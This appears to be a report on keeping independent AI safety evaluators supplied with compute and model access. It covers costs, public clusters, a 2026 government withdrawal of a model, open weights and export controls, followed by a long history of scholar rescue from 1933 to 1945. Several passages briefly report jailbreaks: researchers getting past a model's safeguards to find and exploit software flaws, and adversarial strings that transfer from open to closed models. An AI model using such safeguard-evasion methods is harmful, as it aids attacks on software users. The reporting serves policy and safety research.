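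*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) covers 500 large AI computing clusters. Companies' share of the clusters' total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, and governments and universities held most of the rest. These shares are approximate because the dataset includes only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. Princeton University announced in 2024 that it was buying 300 H100 chips, and Meta planned to have 350,000 that year.

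None of these studies reports separately on non-profit evaluators. Many evaluators may care more about the price of queries than about chips, since they mostly study models that run on the developer's machines. OpenAI gives a useful yardstick in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), where it reported in November that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. If ten people outside the company used as much on 230 working days a year, the cost would be:

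10 × $2,400 × 230 = $5.52 million a year

An evaluator with a budget of $6 million would have 8% left for salaries and all other expenses. At that rate, the $50,000 in credits that Thinking Machines Lab offers safety researchers would last one person about 21 working days.

An outside team doesn't have to match OpenAI, whose researchers build models as well as study them. At a tenth of OpenAI's rate, the cost is $552,000, which a well-funded non-profit can afford. But a team on that budget will run fewer and shorter tests, so it may miss behaviour that appears only once in thousands of attempts or after days of work.

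### Public computers

Governments offer researchers free computing time, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has run a shared cluster for safety research. Most of the details below date from 2025, and the waiting times are approximate.

| Programme | Size | Who may apply | Who can end an allocation | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, US | Time on federal machines and credits from companies; over 400 research teams by mid-2025 | Researchers and teachers at US institutions, including non-profits | The National Science Foundation, or whoever supplies the resource | A month or more |
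| AI Factories, EU | 19 sites | Mainly start-ups and smaller companies; scientists through separate calls | EuroHPC, the European supercomputing body, or the host site | Days to weeks for companies, longer for scientists |
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 Nvidia chips | UK-based researchers and some companies | The government's research funding agency | Weeks for small requests, months for large ones |
| CAIS cluster | 256 Nvidia A100 chips at its launch in 2023 | AI safety researchers | CAIS | Depends on the application round |

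The allocations are useful but modest. A European company can get up to 50,000 chip-hours through the middle tier of the AI Factories scheme, worth $150,000 at a commercial price of $3 an hour. A ten-person team spending at OpenAI's rate would use that up in just over six working days.

A bigger limitation is that a public supercomputer can't run a model whose weights the developer keeps secret. An evaluator can use Isambard-AI to retrain an open-weight model or study its internal activity, but not to test an unreleased model from Anthropic. The NAIRR pilot, a public programme, partly solves this by giving researchers credits for closed commercial models, including up to $1 million that OpenAI promised for research on subjects such as safety. However, OpenAI decides whether to renew its credits.

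The National Deep Inference Fabric, a Northeastern University project with $9 million from the National Science Foundation (NSF), is particularly useful for safety research. It runs large open-weight models and lets researchers read and change the models' internal activity over the internet, so a small group can do work that would otherwise require its own servers. The project depends on the NSF, which ended well over a thousand grants in 2025.

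Political changes can also affect planned computers. In August 2024 a new British government shelved £1.3 billion of its predecessor's computing plans, including £500 million for the programme to which Isambard-AI belongs. A research group could have lost years of planning even if no one in government had an opinion about its work. The government later promised to expand the programme twentyfold by 2030.

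### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The US government restricted access to Fable 5 three days after its public release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

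*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of how far countries can rely on foreign AI, says the order came from the Commerce Department. It reports that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. Peter Swire, who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, thinks the government wanted to stop Americans from using the models too. He told Scientific American that export controls were just the legal tool (*The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*). The order itself mentioned only foreigners.

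A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code that exploited a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company tested weaker models and found they could do the same things. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but several of the weaker models were on sale to the public, so anyone with the Amazon report could check it.

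The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after what Miller (2026) describes in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* as a Commerce Department review. Access returned on 1 July, about 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it.

Outside tests of Fable 5 had to stop during that time, even those by American researchers. Before the release, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped test the safeguards. The best-documented complaints came from people who defend computer systems. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the order. They argued that it disarmed defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu filled the gap with its model GLM-5.2.

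Three weeks is a short interruption for a long study, and most safety research could continue on other models. But evaluators often have only a week or two with a new model before people start to rely on it. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, the order would have cut off the British institute and foreign researchers at American universities, but not American researchers.

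The model was also different when it returned. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports a score of 54.8% on Mercor's own software engineering test, about 10 points lower than in June. An evaluator who started testing before the withdrawal and finished after the model returned would have mixed results from two different systems under one name.

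### Open-weight models as insurance

No developer or government can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, which is the strongest argument for using such models as insurance. Keeping a copy is also cheap. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Running the model costs much more. It needs about ten chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the parameters, and 16 would be more practical. At $3 per chip-hour, 16 chips cost about $420,000 for a year of continuous use. A group could rent them for a few weeks at a time, but only if chips are available when it needs them.

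Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones vary. Epoch AI put the average gap at about three months in October 2025, on a scale that combines many tests. After the Fable 5 withdrawal, the security expert Bruce Schneier said people should assume a gap of less than a year, according to Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026).

The gap also depends on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs code in Google's browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the comparison reflects what the models can do rather than what a customer would get.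 A researcher who had only Kimi K3 would have badly underestimated the hacking ability of the best models.

Findings about how open-weight models behave may not carry over to closed models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) used open-weight models to develop strings of text that defeat safeguards, then tried them on closed models. Their combined attack worked about 87% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but only 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. Both models are old, but it is still impossible to know how well a result transfers until someone tests the closed model.

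When a team loses access to a closed model, an open-weight model is more useful for developing methods than for producing findings about a particular product. The team can use it to build a test, train staff or develop a way to detect deception, and then apply what it has learned when it regains access. Kimi K3's safeguards also didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the government tests, so researchers can measure its hacking ability without the refusals that spoiled tests of Fable 5.

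Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that relying on open weights is politically riskier than people commonly assume. A government couldn't delete every copy of a Chinese model, but it could bar universities and grant recipients from using even the copies they already have.

### The November 2026 chip rule

American export controls also affect the supply of future open-weight models. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Before the rule, Chinese developers could use Nvidia chips abroad without importing them. If Moonshot lost that access entirely, it would expect the gap between its major releases to double to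 a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Models already downloaded would still work, but they would fall further behind the frontier.

The rule doesn't target safety researchers, but it could affect a group that rents computing power in, say, Malaysia from an operator that also has large Chinese customers. If the operator failed to get a licence, it might have to drop those customers or do without the chips. A research group should therefore ask a foreign host who its other customers are and whether it has a licence. Chinese safety researchers face a more direct risk if they rely on chips that a company rents abroad.

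Controls on chips are also easier to enforce than controls on models. Sherman (2026) argues in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls have historically worked far worse on software and data than on physical goods. Someone can copy a model in hours, whereas chips need factories, shipping and a building with a large power supply. Many public machines outside the United States, including Isambard-AI, run on Nvidia chips. An organisation that moves its computing abroad escapes some American pressure, but its host may still need US government permission to buy new hardware.

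### What a research group can do

A research group can prepare for a loss of access in several ways. The Fable 5 withdrawal provides a rough test of each.

| Safeguard | Use during the June 2026 withdrawal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts with several providers | Work could continue on other companies' models | No other model could replace Fable 5 in a study of Fable 5 |
| Stored open weights | Work on methods could continue without any developer | The models trail the frontier and are expensive to run |
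| Stored test sets and logs | Researchers could repeat a test in July and see what had changed | They preserve past results but don't restore access |
| Contract with a notice period | None, because Anthropic had to obey at once | It binds the developer but not the government |

Having several providers protects a research group best against a decision by one company, and less well if the companies answer to the same government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. A group with accounts at both Anthropic and OpenAI could have lost access to the newest models from each in the same month.

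Stored test sets are the cheapest protection and probably the most neglected. Mercor could measure the change in Fable 5 because it had run the same test in June. Researchers should also record the exact model version, date, settings and every refusal. Researchers with secret test questions need to keep them on their own machines and check how long the developer will retain them, as the ARC Prize Foundation did.

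Notice periods matter most when a developer withdraws a model for ordinary commercial reasons. In March 2023 OpenAI gave less than a week's notice that it would shut down Codex, a programming model that about a hundred academic papers had used. After researchers complained, OpenAI kept the model available to them through a special programme. A contract could guarantee several months' notice and continued access to the exact version under study. Keeping an old model running costs the developer money, so a small group may lack the bargaining power to get such terms by itself.

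Only the government can protect researchers from its own orders. On 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls, it approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, which shows that officials could make exceptions for named users. Evaluators could ask for a standing exemption before the next order, but officials would decide who counts as an evaluator and could leave out a group whose reports had annoyed them.

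## The archival record of scholar rescue, 1933 to 1945

Researchers who lose their posts or funding for political reasons can sometimes continue their work if another institution takes them in. The best-documented large-scale attempt to arrange this began in 1933, when Germany's new Nazi government started to drive Jewish and politically suspect academics out of the universities. The organisations that helped them kept thousands of files, many of which are now in Oxford and New York. The files show how these organisations raised money, found posts and got people across borders, and they include letters from people who got no help.

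### The law of April 1933

German professors were civil servants, so the government could remove them through a civil service law. It issued one on 7 April 1933, less than ten weeks after Hitler became chancellor. Section 3, in Tschentscher's translation, *Law for the Re-Establishment of Lifelong Civil Service*, forced out officials "not of Aryan descent", except those who had been in service since 1 August 1914. A regulation four days later classed anyone with one Jewish parent or grandparent as non-Aryan. It also exempted men who had fought at the front and those who had lost a father or son in the First World War, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Regulation Concerning the Requirement that Civil Servants Be Aryans* (1933). People with less than ten years' service got no pension, as German History in Documents and Images' *Law for the Reestablishment of the Professional Civil Service*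 (1933) shows, so the law hit younger academics' finances hardest.

The exemptions only delayed dismissal. Benno Landsberger, an expert on ancient Mesopotamia, kept his chair at Leipzig until 1935 and then lost it under the same law.

Estimates of how many scholars were dismissed differ widely. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Dismissal Letter for Professor Eugen Mittwoch* gives 2,000 to 3,000 in Germany and Austria by 1938. Stortz (2003), in *Rescue Our Family From a Living Death*, cites a maximum of 3,120 university teachers and a separate estimate that 45% of all university positions were affected. The 45% figure is probably too high. Grüttner (2022), in *The Expulsion of Academic Teaching Staff from German Universities, 1933–45*, used new data and found that the purge affected about a fifth of academic staff, about 80% of them on antisemitic grounds. Stortz says the counts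 conflict because the war destroyed many archives and the surviving personnel records often don't separate dismissals from ordinary retirements.

Few colleagues protested, but Otto Krayer, a young non-Jewish pharmacologist, did. When the government offered him the chair of a dismissed Jewish professor, he refused it in writing because he thought the dismissals unjust. The government then banned him from state laboratories and libraries, and he left for the United States.

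### The Academic Assistance Council

William Beveridge, the director of the London School of Economics, read about the first dismissals in a newspaper while visiting Vienna. He returned to London and founded the Academic Assistance Council, which first met on 23 May 1933, less than seven weeks after the law. The physicist Ernest Rutherford became its president and the physiologist A. V. Hill its vice-president. In 1936, when the founders no longer expected the crisis to pass, they made it permanent as the Society for the Protection of Science and Learning. It still exists as Cara, the Council for At-Risk Academics.

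The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had urged Beveridge to create a "University in Exile" for the dismissed scholars. Beveridge thought this impractical and decided to place them in existing universities, according to *Nazi persecution*, a lecture by the pharmacologist Ralph Kohn (2009) on the Council's early years. Beveridge's plan was cheaper and quicker, but it dispersed people who had worked together.

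According to Cara's *Our History*, the Council had raised nearly £10,000 by August 1933, and the Council and its successor had together raised £100,000 by 1939. Most of the early money came from British academics, and some from a Jewish relief fund. LSE staff gave between 1% and 3% of their salaries. *Wandering Scholars* (Thomson, February 1939) put the total at £80,000 over five years. That roughly fits Cara's figure, which covers a longer period and may include university contributions.

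A scholar with a family could get £250 a year and a single scholar about £180. At the higher rate, £10,000 would pay for 40 one-year grants, and £100,000 would pay for 400. The Council could not support hundreds of people indefinitely on that budget, so it gave them grants for one year while it looked for posts for them.

Loewenau (2017), in *Reason for Dismissal? — Jewish Faith*, uses the Society's files on neurologists and psychologists to describe how it chose whom to help. Applicants filled in a four-page questionnaire about their work, income, family and languages, the reason for their dismissal, and the countries where they would be willing to live. They also supplied a list of publications and several references, and it helped to know someone famous in Britain or America. The Society used the answers to judge how urgent a case was. However, academic excellence remained its main test,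 according to Nossum's (2013) study of its mathematicians, *The Society for the Protection of Science and Learning as a patron*.

The Council was careful not to offend the German government in public. If Germany had banned it, German citizens could no longer have written to it legally, and rescue would have become almost impossible. Some of its leaders also feared that opponents would dismiss it as a Jewish pressure group, and the Royal Society, which gave it office space, wanted no Jewish members on the Council's executive committee. This caution let the Council keep corresponding with people in Germany, but it also meant some silence and a concession to prejudice. By 1935 the Council was condemning the dismissals openly. Walter Adams, its general secretary, later used its records to argue against attending Göttingen University's 200th anniversary. He wrote in the Times that 22% of the faculty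 had lost their posts, as JTA's *Over Fifth of Goettingen Staff Ousted Since 1933* reported.

Most British vice-chancellors who answered Rutherford's appeal offered laboratory facilities, but many were unsure about paying anyone. Another member of the House of Lords told him it was "an act of treachery to spend a penny" on bringing in foreigners to compete for scarce posts. The British Medical Association also lobbied against refugee doctors, and the government capped the number of Austrian doctors at fifty a year.

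Refugee scholars were not completely safe in Britain either. In 1940, when a German invasion seemed likely, the government interned about 27,000 people as "enemy aliens", including many refugees from the Nazis. The Society now had to rescue scholars from British camps. Its secretary, Esther Simpson, tried to show that each of them had been doing work of national importance. Erwin Stengel, an Austrian psychiatrist, had been doing research at a mental hospital in Bristol. The hospital's superintendent praised his work but wouldn't say it was of immediate national importance. Stengel was released by late October, after about four months of internment, largely because the government had changed its policy.

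### The Notgemeinschaft and Istanbul

The refugees also organised themselves. Philipp Schwartz, a Jewish pathologist from Frankfurt, fled to Zurich in the spring of 1933. There he and other dismissed professors set up an advice office that became the Notgemeinschaft Deutscher Wissenschaftler im Ausland (Emergency Association of German Scholars Abroad). It had little money, but its members knew which scholars were looking for work.

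Turkey happened to need professors because its president, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, wanted a modern university in Istanbul. His government had hired the Swiss educationist Albert Malche to plan it. A rabbi in Zurich forwarded Schwartz a postcard about Malche's work, and Schwartz telegraphed Malche. That summer Schwartz met Turkey's education minister, Reşit Galip, in Ankara, hoping for three jobs, and after seven hours he had 30, according to Physics Today's *The unlikely haven for 1930s German scientists* (2018).

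Formal offers followed quickly. On 21 September, Malche wrote to Fritz Neumark in Frankfurt to offer him a chair and promised to send a contract once Neumark accepted (We Refugees Archive, *Appointment as professor of Fritz Neumark to the academic chair in Istanbul*, 1933). By the end of the year, 42 German academics were working in Istanbul, most of them on five-year contracts at salaries close to their old ones. No other rescue of the period gave so many people such good terms so soon. Turkey could do this because it needed the people it hired and paid them itself. It had spent 2.4 million Turkish pounds on the programme by 1938, according to Refugee History's *Jewish Academic Solidarity in Turkish Exile*.

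The government dismissed dozens of Turkish professors almost overnight to make room for the émigrés. Some of the émigrés could not do their work. For example, customs officers confiscated 18 boxes of laboratory equipment from the physicist Arthur von Hippel, who tried to build instruments from things he found in bazaars and left for Copenhagen in 1934. Most of the émigrés eventually moved to Britain or the United States.

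Estimates of how many people Turkey took in depend on who is counted. Kohn's lecture credits the Notgemeinschaft with about 50 placements at Istanbul University. *German-Speaking Academic Émigrés in Turkey of the 1940s* (Tomenendal, Özdemir and Mercan, 2010) gives a figure of about 144 émigré professors in the 1930s and 1940s. Refugee History's total of about 800 covers German-speaking experts of every kind.

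Refugee professors in Turkey also paid part of their salaries into a fund for colleagues in difficulty. Most contributors did not know who received the money, because Schwartz and one colleague handled the details. Fritz Rudolf Kraus worked on short, badly paid contracts at Istanbul's archaeological museums. He was reluctant to ask for charity, but he borrowed from the fund in 1940 and later repaid the loan. The secrecy protected him from embarrassment, though contributors had to trust two men whose decisions they could not check.

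Around 1936 the British society took over the Notgemeinschaft's staff and files. Combining the records made sense because a university with a vacancy could then consult one list of candidates instead of two incomplete ones.

### The Warburg library

Most rescues moved one scholar and perhaps a family. According to Cara, the Academic Assistance Council also helped bring a whole research library and six of its staff to London in 1933. The art historian Aby Warburg had built the private library in Hamburg to study how ancient images and ideas survived in later culture. His family continued to support it after he died in 1929. About 60,000 books left Hamburg by ship in December 1933.

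The library was easier to move than a university department because it belonged to a family rather than the state, and its most important possessions were books, which could be packed in crates. The staff mattered as much as the books, because Warburg had arranged the shelves by his own ideas and a new librarian might not have understood the order. The library also moved early, while its owners could still negotiate with the German authorities.

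In London the library could take in other refugees, and Ernst Gombrich, later one of the best-known art historians of the century, worked there as a research fellow. The institute had no permanent owner in Britain for its first decade there, until the University of London took it over in 1944.

### The Emergency Committee and the New School

The main American rescue organisation, the Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced German Scholars, began in New York in May 1933. Alfred Cohn, Bernard Flexner and Fred Stein approached Stephen Duggan, who ran the Institute of International Education, and the four founded it together. The committee changed "German" to "Foreign" in its name in 1938. Foundations supplied most of its money. Edward R. Murrow, later famous as a broadcaster, was its assistant secretary until 1935 and looked for universities willing to take the scholars.

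The committee gave grants to colleges and universities that agreed to employ the scholars, as New York Public Library's *Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced Foreign Scholars records* describes, and only later added fellowships, mainly for artists and writers. Its executive committee approved each case, but a scholar whom no university wanted had little chance. About 6,000 people appealed to the committee over twelve years, and it made grants for 335. It spent $800,000, according to Epstein in *Book Review*, or roughly $2,400 for each scholar it supported.

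Alvin Johnson, the economist who directed the New School for Social Research in New York, took up the idea that Beveridge had rejected. In 1933 he opened a University in Exile with an all-refugee faculty. The businessman Hiram Halle paid much of the initial cost, and the Rockefeller Foundation contributed later. Johnson knew the work of many German social scientists from editing an encyclopedia, and he concentrated on their fields. The University in Exile became the New School's graduate faculty, and the school eventually hired 180 refugee scholars.

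Johnson's approach kept colleagues together and avoided having to persuade dozens of cautious departments, but it depended heavily on one energetic director and his donors. The New School shows that a new university could absorb many scholars, though Beveridge was probably right that one such university could not have absorbed them all.

### A post, a grant and a visa

The organisations differed in size and wealth but came to work in similar ways. A central office kept a file on each scholar, with references and publications, and sent suitable names to universities. If a university was interested, the office looked for money to cover part of the salary for a year or two. In the United States the money went to the university. When the funding ended, the university could keep the scholar at its own expense. Otherwise, the scholar could use the funded period to find a better post.

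The Rockefeller Foundation, which had financed European research for years, usually paid half of a scholar's salary, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. Other donors, such as the Emergency Committee, often helped with the rest. Paying half made the money go further and showed that someone else valued the scholar. It also favoured universities that could raise the other half during the Depression.

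In the United States the promised post mattered even more than the money, because it could qualify a scholar for a visa. American law set yearly quotas for immigrants from each country. Section 4(d) of the Immigration Act of 1924 exempted people who had worked as professors for the previous two years and were coming to continue that work, along with their wives and unmarried children under 18. There was no limit on these visas, but Laurel Leff, who wrote *Well Worth Saving*, told Inside Higher Ed that the government issued only 944 of them between 1933 and 1941.

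American officials read the rule as narrowly as they could. They required continuous teaching in the two years before emigration, which excluded many people because the Nazis had dismissed them. They also rejected researchers and librarians who had not taught in a classroom, and insisted on an appointment of one or two years in America. A scholar with a willing host could therefore still be rejected. Leff blames hostility within the State Department toward foreigners and Jews.

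The committees could not remove these obstacles, but they could prepare for them by writing the right kind of job offer. Such work needs someone who knows the rules well and does it every day, and at the British society that person was largely Simpson, whom refugees remembered long afterwards.

### The selection dispute at the Rockefeller Foundation

The Rockefeller Foundation began its first programme for dismissed scholars in 1933 and a second, for people in greater danger, in 1940. Its staff argued about the second programme in memoranda, where they wrote with unusual bluntness about the problem of selection.

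On 3 June 1940, as France was collapsing, the foundation's director for the social sciences, Joseph Willits, wrote a memorandum titled "If Hitler Wins". He expected enormous pressure on the foundation to become a relief organisation, but wanted it to "shop for the best" scholars from the conquered countries and bring over only them. He proposed doing this "cold-bloodedly", because it would also improve American universities.

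Thomas Appleget, a vice-president, objected on 9 July. He thought the foundation would confuse the "hardboiled desire to save intellect" with the "humanitarian desire to save lives". He also expected a flood of requests, and resentment among those the foundation turned down. He preferred to give $100,000 to the Institute of International Education and let the institute choose.

Two days later Appleget changed his mind. He now argued that no other organisation was as well equipped to select the scholars, and that handing the choice to someone else would be "a meaningless smoke screen". This is a good argument against the common practice of using intermediaries to distance a donor from painful choices. The donor is still partly responsible for the choices it pays another body to make, especially if everyone knows what it wants. But an intermediary can still be useful when the donor has an interest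 in the result, which was not Appleget's problem.

The foundation adopted Willits's plan. Candidates had to be outstanding, in their productive years, without a post and generally in some danger. They also had to be likely to strengthen American scholarship and have an assurance of at least two years' teaching. These rules grew harder to defend as it became clear that people who stayed behind might die. In May 1942 Willits nevertheless urged the foundation to wind the programme down, because it was taking on "the character of a relief program".

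The argument for selecting on merit was that money and posts were scarce and universities would accept a distinguished scholar more readily than an unknown one. The Archive Center also says that immigration quotas prevented the foundation from bringing in more people. The quotas can only be part of the explanation, because visas for professors were exempt from them. In the second programme, the foundation set aside money for 100 scholars and awarded 89 grants, so money was not the main limit by then.

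Only 52 of the 89 people reached America and took up posts. Another six spent part of their travel money but could not get out of Europe. The foundation cancelled the other 31 grants because the scholars either could not leave or declined the offer.

The Nobel Prize-winning physiologist Otto Meyerhof was among those who got out. By July 1940 he had a post at the University of Pennsylvania and an American visa, but the French authorities would not let a German citizen leave. The foundation's officer in Lisbon, Alexander Makinsky, booked places on a ship but lost them because he couldn't pay in full. Smugglers working with an American religious charity finally got Meyerhof and his wife out of France, across the Pyrenees on foot. Meyerhof had a Nobel Prize, a post, a visa and a rich foundation's support, so his difficulty leaving suggests that most others had little hope.

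### Whom the tests left out

Leff follows eight scholars, none of them famous, who tried to reach the United States. Only one obtained both a teaching offer and a professor's visa, according to The Nation's *WWII's Refugee Academics and the Myth of a Welcoming American Academy*. Leff concludes that successful candidates had to be world-class and well connected, could not be "too old or too young, too right or too left" and, above all, could not seem too Jewish. Some American colleges told the Emergency Committee that they would take only "Aryans".

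Young scholars had not yet made their names, and American universities feared that they would compete with young Americans. The fear had some basis, since more than 2,000 American professors had lost their jobs between 1930 and 1933. Older scholars had only a few working years left before the university would owe them a pension. Age mattered differently in Britain, where Loewenau found that the Society dealt faster with applications from younger neuroscientists, who usually spoke better English and were more willing to go to the colonies or work unpaid for a time.

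Women had a further disadvantage. The zoologist Leonore Brecher and the physicist Marie Anna Schirmann had remained in junior posts because their universities refused them, as women, the qualification they needed to become professors. American selectors then counted the junior posts against them. In *Ordinary Courage* (Horowitz 2020), an interview about the book, Leff says that a test of achievement also measures the obstacles others have already put in a person's way. Brecher was deported from Vienna and murdered by the Germans near Minsk.

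Researchers at Northeastern University identified 80 women scientists and mathematicians in the Emergency Committee's records, four of whom had received grants, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Forgotten Women Scientists Who Fled the Holocaust for the United States*. That is 5%, close to the rate of about 5.6% for all applicants, so the comparison does not show that the committee treated women who applied much worse than men. Women may have lost out earlier, when universities denied them the posts that made an application look strong, or when women decided it was pointless to apply.

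Persistence could help someone who was not famous. Hedwig Kohn, a physicist, had escaped to Sweden and faced being sent back. Esther Brunauer, who worked for the American Association of University Women, had no formal duty to help Kohn but wrote to the presidents of seven colleges and asked them to act at once. Kohn reached the United States and later taught at Wellesley College.

People the committee turned down could still survive. Some found jobs without its help, went to other countries or came on ordinary visas, as Leff notes in Northeastern University's *Professors uncover lost stories of WWII refugee-scholars*.

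### Marc Bloch

Marc Bloch was a famous French historian who had helped to found the Annales school, which turned historians' attention from kings and battles to economic and social life. He was Jewish, and when Dartmouth College asked the Rockefeller Foundation for an economic historian who was not "obviously Jewish", the foundation ruled him out even though it considered him a scholar of the first rank, according to The Nation.

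The foundation gave Bloch a place in its emergency programme, and he, his wife and four of their six children received American visas. The two eldest were to receive theirs later, probably because the visa rule for professors covered only children under 18. Bloch refused to leave without them. Makinsky, who would have had to find eight places on one boat, wrote that he was "completely out of sympathy" with this decision.

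Then a new French law barred men between 18 and 40 from leaving, which trapped Bloch's older sons. Bloch stayed with them and joined the Resistance, and the Germans shot him in June 1944.

Bloch had money, a sponsor and a visa, but the plan failed because it did not accommodate his family. Few parents would have decided differently, though Makinsky's irritation is understandable, since he was trying to get many people out through one crowded port. Bloch could not easily have started earlier, because he was serving in the French army until the defeat.

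### What the totals count

The best-known figures measure different things and cannot be added together, because several organisations often helped the same person.

| Organisation | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Society for the Protection of Science and Learning | 2,541 | People on file from 1933 to 1945, with or without help |
| The Society and its partners | About 550 permanent and 330 temporary | Posts found in dozens of countries by February 1939 |
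| Emergency Committee | 335 | Scholars who received support, from some 6,000 appeals |
| Rockefeller Foundation | 303 | Scholars awarded aid in both programmes |
| New School | 180 | Refugee scholars it eventually hired |

The British figure is the easiest to misread. Nossum found that the Society's help to the people in its files ranged from essentially nothing to paying for their move and a new start at a British university. Cara says that about two thousand people "were saved in those early years". Hektoen International, a medical history journal, reports that at least 900 scholars had been helped by the time war broke out, which fits the placement figures from early 1939 much better. Cara may also be counting families or people who received only minor help, and the charity still raises money partly on the strength of this history.

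Rockefeller's figure of 303 also needs correcting because it includes the 37 late grants that brought nobody to America. At most 266 scholars, therefore, took up posts with the foundation's support.

Demand rose much faster than placements. *Aid for Refugee Scholars* (Beveridge, December 1938) reported that events in Germany, Czechoslovakia and Italy had trebled the Society's waiting lists. The organisations had known since 1933 that more people might need help, but they could not expand that quickly because they depended on gifts and vacancies.

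Success stories also distort the record. Cara lists 16 Nobel Prize winners among the people it helped, Kohn's lecture lists 18, and almost every history of the subject mentions Einstein. Famous refugees left books, students and grateful institutions. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As scholars tried to flee the Nazis, U.S. universities closed their doors* (2020) quotes Leff as writing that "those who survive calamitous events shape the history of the period", while people often forget the dead. Even Leff's eight cases are people whose letters survive. A scholar who never wrote to a committee, or whom a consul turned away at the door, may have left no trace.

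The committees backed people who already had strong reputations, some of whom would have succeeded anywhere, so the fame of some survivors can't show that the committees chose well. Judging the choices would require knowing what the rejected candidates could have done. Economists have since measured how the dismissals affected research in Germany and in the countries that took people in, which is a different question.

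### How far the comparison with AI researchers goes

The largest difference between the scholars' situation and that of AI researchers today is the danger. The Nazis murdered many of the scholars who could not leave, while AI researchers who come under pressure mostly lose money, model access or a post. If a host turns down an AI evaluator, the evaluator can usually find a well-paid job in industry. A selection rule that was appalling in 1940 might therefore be reasonable for allocating fellowships today.

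The early years are a closer parallel to independent AI safety research than the war years, because the organisers then thought they were saving careers. According to Kohn, Hill wrote to Beveridge in 1934 that the dismissed academics' lives were not at risk, but that they would have to earn a living in some other way and would disappear from scholarship and science. He was terribly wrong about the risk to their lives. But he and Beveridge had built the Council to deal with the loss of scholars to other work, which is also the main danger for independent AI safety research.

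In 1933 a dismissed professor would often take a temporary post at a fraction of the old salary because there was nothing else. AI companies now compete for the people a host institution would want to keep, so half of an academic salary would attract few of them. A host also can't supply everything an evaluator needs. A historian could work in almost any good library, but an evaluator of unreleased models depends on the developer for access. Von Hippel was in a similar position when he had a post in Istanbul but customs held his instruments.

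The Council's early silence would also be harder to copy. The Council could rescue people without criticising Germany in public, but an evaluator who stops publishing criticism has given up much of the work a rescue is meant to protect.

The way the rescue was organised applies better to AI safety. A small office with a register, standard forms and agreed grants could find hosts for researchers much faster than they could on their own. The register would be short because the field is small. Someone would still have to know the visa rules and keep in touch with universities before a crisis, work that Simpson did during one.

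Timing probably matters at least as much. The Academic Assistance Council began work within seven weeks of the law, and Schwartz had secured posts in Turkey by the end of the summer. A Canadian version of the British society started only in 1939 and soon failed, although Stortz attributes this largely to prejudice in the universities and official hostility to refugees. War and closed borders also explain much of why Rockefeller's late grants did poorly, so nobody can say how much an earlier start alone would have achieved. But the early organisers had options that later ones lacked, including legal departure from Germany and time to negotiate a contract.

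Hosts may have less time to help AI researchers than they had to help the scholars of the 1930s, because AI researchers can accept another job within weeks. A host that waits until a team has lost its funding to discuss salaries and contracts may find that half the team has already left. Universities and institutes could agree in advance how many people they would take, who would pay for the first year and what would happen to the team's data.

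## Natural experiments: what expulsion and emigration did to research

The rescue organisations' files record who found a post, but not how much research Germany lost or other countries gained. Since about 2010, economists have tried to measure this by matching lists of dismissed scholars with records of publications, citations and patents. They call the dismissals a natural experiment because an outside event removed many scholars from some departments and none from others.

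### Separating cause from effect

Good researchers tend to work in good departments, so it is hard to tell how much the department contributes to their success. A strong department attracts the best students, and a new laboratory can raise everyone's output. A simple comparison of strong and weak departments therefore exaggerates the effect of colleagues and teachers.

The civil service law of April 1933 avoids much of this problem because the government removed people for their ancestry or politics, which had nothing to do with whether their department was improving or declining. The losses also varied widely, from nobody in some science departments to more than 60% of the staff in others. According to the economist Fabian Waldinger's *Quality Matters* (2010), Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians in 1933 and 1934 and Berlin lost 5 of 13, while Munich and Hamburg lost none. At a banquet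 in 1934, the Nazi education minister asked David Hilbert, Göttingen's most famous mathematician, how mathematics was doing there without Jewish influence, and Hilbert replied that there was really none any more.

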